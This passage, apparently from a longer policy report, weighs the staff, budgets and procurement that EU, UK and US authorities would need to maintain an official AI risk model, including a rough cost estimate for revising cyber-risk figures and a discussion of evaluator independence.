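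Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (September 2026). If AI capabilities doubled every four months, they would double about ten times between that report and the start of 2030.

The EU unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. According to tportal, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in January 2026, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but no direct experience in AI safety. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor, as lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times. He and the scientific panel's 60 independent members may help with review, but they don't replace full-time testers.

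The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better resourced. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an additional £120 million in October 2026. AISI says that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This experience helps when testing those companies' AI models, though a regulator would need rules for staff who move between it and the companies.

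An official risk model also has to survive government reorganisations. The UK dissolved AISI's parent department in 2026 and divided its responsibilities among three others, according to the government web page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. A reference protocol is useful only if someone keeps running it the same way after such a change.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's $10 million allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move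 three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House.

Being closer to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings. Companies and independent researchers can check an official risk model only if the authority publishes its evidence. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its findings from political pressure.

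### What governments pay for outside help

The EU has already started buying the parts of something like an official risk model. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported on 2 May that the Commission had opened a €9 million tender in six lots. A copy of the notice on lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija* shows that five of the lots cover specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes.

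Another copy, on the German tender site AuftragSelect, lists the work that the lots share. Contractors must hold risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds. They must also develop evaluation tools private to the Commission, which makes test answers less likely to leak into an AI model's training data. These contracts could supply much of the structure of an official risk model, though only the EU institutions could give the resulting numbers legal force.

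The research non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot and will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. In *AI safety project work* (2026), Technopolis Group announces its role in modelling sociotechnical risks.

The €9 million averages €1.5 million per lot, but procurement was slow. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Technopolis announced its work on 6 February 2026, nine months after MLex reported the tender. If capabilities double every four months, they would double more than twice in that time. An authority that revises every four months could not finish a tender like this one within a cycle, so it needs contractors on standing agreements.

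The UK has bought smaller pieces of work:

| Work | Date of notice | Value excluding VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and autonomy evaluations | July 2025 | £5 million |
| Chemical and biological evaluations | August 2024 | £950,000 (estimate) |
| Delivery of the International AI Safety Report | May 2025 | £720,000 |
| Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | October 2025 | £63,543 |

The largest of these contracts went to Rethink Priorities UK. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million, half the final value. The department used an existing purchasing system instead of advertising a new tender, and still received 18 bids. An AI authority could use a similar system to save time while still attracting competing bids.

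DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) allowed one month for bids and 12 months for the work, which included support for a human uplift study. Even if DSIT had chosen a supplier the day bidding closed, the work would have ended 13 months after the notice. The contract for the International AI Safety Report, described in DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), paid an organisation to recruit the experts needed to deliver the report. Recruiting qualified people can therefore be a substantial expense in itself.

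DSIT awarded the review of AISI's methods to SaferAI, the non-profit behind the prototype risk model. According to its *Justification* (2025), the department held no competition because it judged that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. If so few organisations can review a risk model, an authority that adopted SaferAI's method might struggle to find a reviewer who had not helped to build it.

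### An estimate for cyber risk

The following rough estimate, based partly on invented figures, compares one revision a year with one every four months. It covers only cyberattacks, using SaferAI's nine scenarios and nine experts for each scenario. Each employee is assumed to cost £120,000 a year, including overheads, and each expert to work for ten days at £800 a day.

Fourteen permanent staff track releases, manage access and maintain the tests. Each revision takes another 24 person-months, mostly for expert estimates and consultation. It also requires 20 test runs, because the authority tests five AI models on two benchmarks under two protocols. The runs cost £25,000 each, about as much as ARC Prize's tests of Astra. The costs of new tests, an uplift study and outside reviews are based on the UK contracts, assuming the initial £2.5 million for cyber and autonomy evaluations would cover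 a year.

| Yearly cost | One revision | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | £1.68 million | £1.68 million |
| New tests | £2.5 million | £2.5 million |
| Uplift study | £0.95 million | £0.95 million |
| Staff time on revisions | £0.24 million | £0.72 million |
| Outside experts | £0.65 million | £1.94 million |
| Test runs | £0.5 million | £1.5 million |
| Outside reviews | £0.06 million | £0.19 million |
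| Total | £6.6 million | £9.5 million |

Revising three times a year instead of once adds £2.9 million, or 44%, to the total cost. The cost of new tests stays the same because AI models reach the ceiling of a benchmark just as soon however often the authority revises its numbers. If each revision cost twice as much as assumed, the increase would be 72%.

Revising the model for one risk area takes 16 full-time staff if done once a year and 20 if done three times. According to tportal, the Commission has singled out four serious threats. If each needed its own team, the four teams would need 64 people for yearly revisions or 80 for three a year. Either total is more than the staff of the EU unit for advanced AI models, which also has to enforce the law. The four teams would cost about £26 million a year for yearly revisions or £38 million for three a year, compared with AISI's £66 million budget.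 The US centre's $10 million would pay for one yearly revision of one risk area, with little left over.

Experts may be harder to find than money. Nine scenarios with nine experts each require 81 people, and three revisions would take each of them 30 days a year. If the authority recruited nine of every 43 specialists it approached, as SaferAI did, it would have to approach almost 390. The EU's scientific panel would be too small even if all 60 members took part, and they have to cover every kind of risk.

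The authority could instead re-estimate three scenarios at each revision, covering all nine over a year. It would then need 27 experts at a time, and three revisions would cost about £8.2 million, but some estimates would be up to a year old. If an AI model reached the ceiling of a benchmark that all nine scenarios used, the authority would have to question all 81 experts at once.

### Borrowing evaluators

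Outside evaluators can add capacity quickly, but the most experienced ones may also work for the developers whose AI models they assess. The AI Office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and the AI Office published its report 14 weeks later.

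Strict independence rules would exclude some of the people who know most about testing frontier AI models. The Commission's *Call for participants* mentions cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators as possible safeguards. Rotation reduces the chance that evaluators become too close to a company, but each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

An authority could also license private evaluators and make developers pay for the tests. This would save public money, but a company that chooses its own evaluator can replace one that reports bad news. According to La Nación, AI companies can already limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. To prevent this, the authority could assign an evaluator to each AI model and collect the fee itself. It would still need its own staff to repeat a sample of the tests, and it would have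 to keep control of the mapping and parameters to remain in charge of the risk model.

Free resources from developers create a similar dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in AI model credits for the UK's biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the additional £120 million for AISI. The credits are not for AISI's evaluations, but a regulator that relied on donated credits for its tests would risk losing them after a result the developer disliked.

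Governments could divide the testing among their institutes. DSIT describes AISI's open-source Inspect platform as an international reference point for AI evaluations. If institutes ran the same protocol on it, each could test some of the AI models and share the scores. But an error in the shared protocol would affect every country's estimate, and an institute that stopped publishing, as the US centre has, would leave a gap. Sharing test questions would also make leaks more likely, though institutes could reduce that risk by sharing the software and results while each kept some of its questions secret.

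AI could save some staff time as well. In a civil service survey that DSIT cites, 57% of the department's staff said that AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. One hour is less than 3% of a working week. Larger savings would have to come from expert estimation. If simulated experts estimated the probabilities, as suggested earlier, each human expert would have 70% fewer answers to give. If the expert bill fell in proportion, three full revisions would cost about £0.6 million instead of £1.94 million. The authority would have to spend part of that saving on checking the simulated answers.

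### Setting only the outcome

Some critics doubt that governments can keep up even with more staff. According to Uuk, a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews found that the gap between AI and policymaking is among the widest ever for a technology. He also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the Commission's working methods are unsuited to such fast change.

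Regulators could instead set only the outcome, such as a maximum level of expected harm, and let companies work out how to meet it. The rule could then stay the same for years. Companies know their own AI models best and could update their calculations as soon as they had new evidence. The United States has moved in this direction, although without a binding limit. In September 2026, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them, according to ABC News.

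Outcome rules work best when the authority can observe the outcome often. Suppose the limit in the invented example is $10 million a year, or one successful attack. If the true rate is twice that, there is still a 14% chance that a year will pass without an attack and the company will appear to have met the limit. If the limit for a catastrophe is a 1 in 100 chance a year, the authority would need about 300 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below the limit.

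For rare harms, the authority therefore has to check estimates in advance. Even if it doesn't write the calculation, it still needs test results, access to AI models and people who understand risk models. An outcome rule might mean less consultation and rulemaking, but it could mean more review. If ten developers each built their own risk model, the authority would have ten sets of scenarios and parameters to check instead of one.
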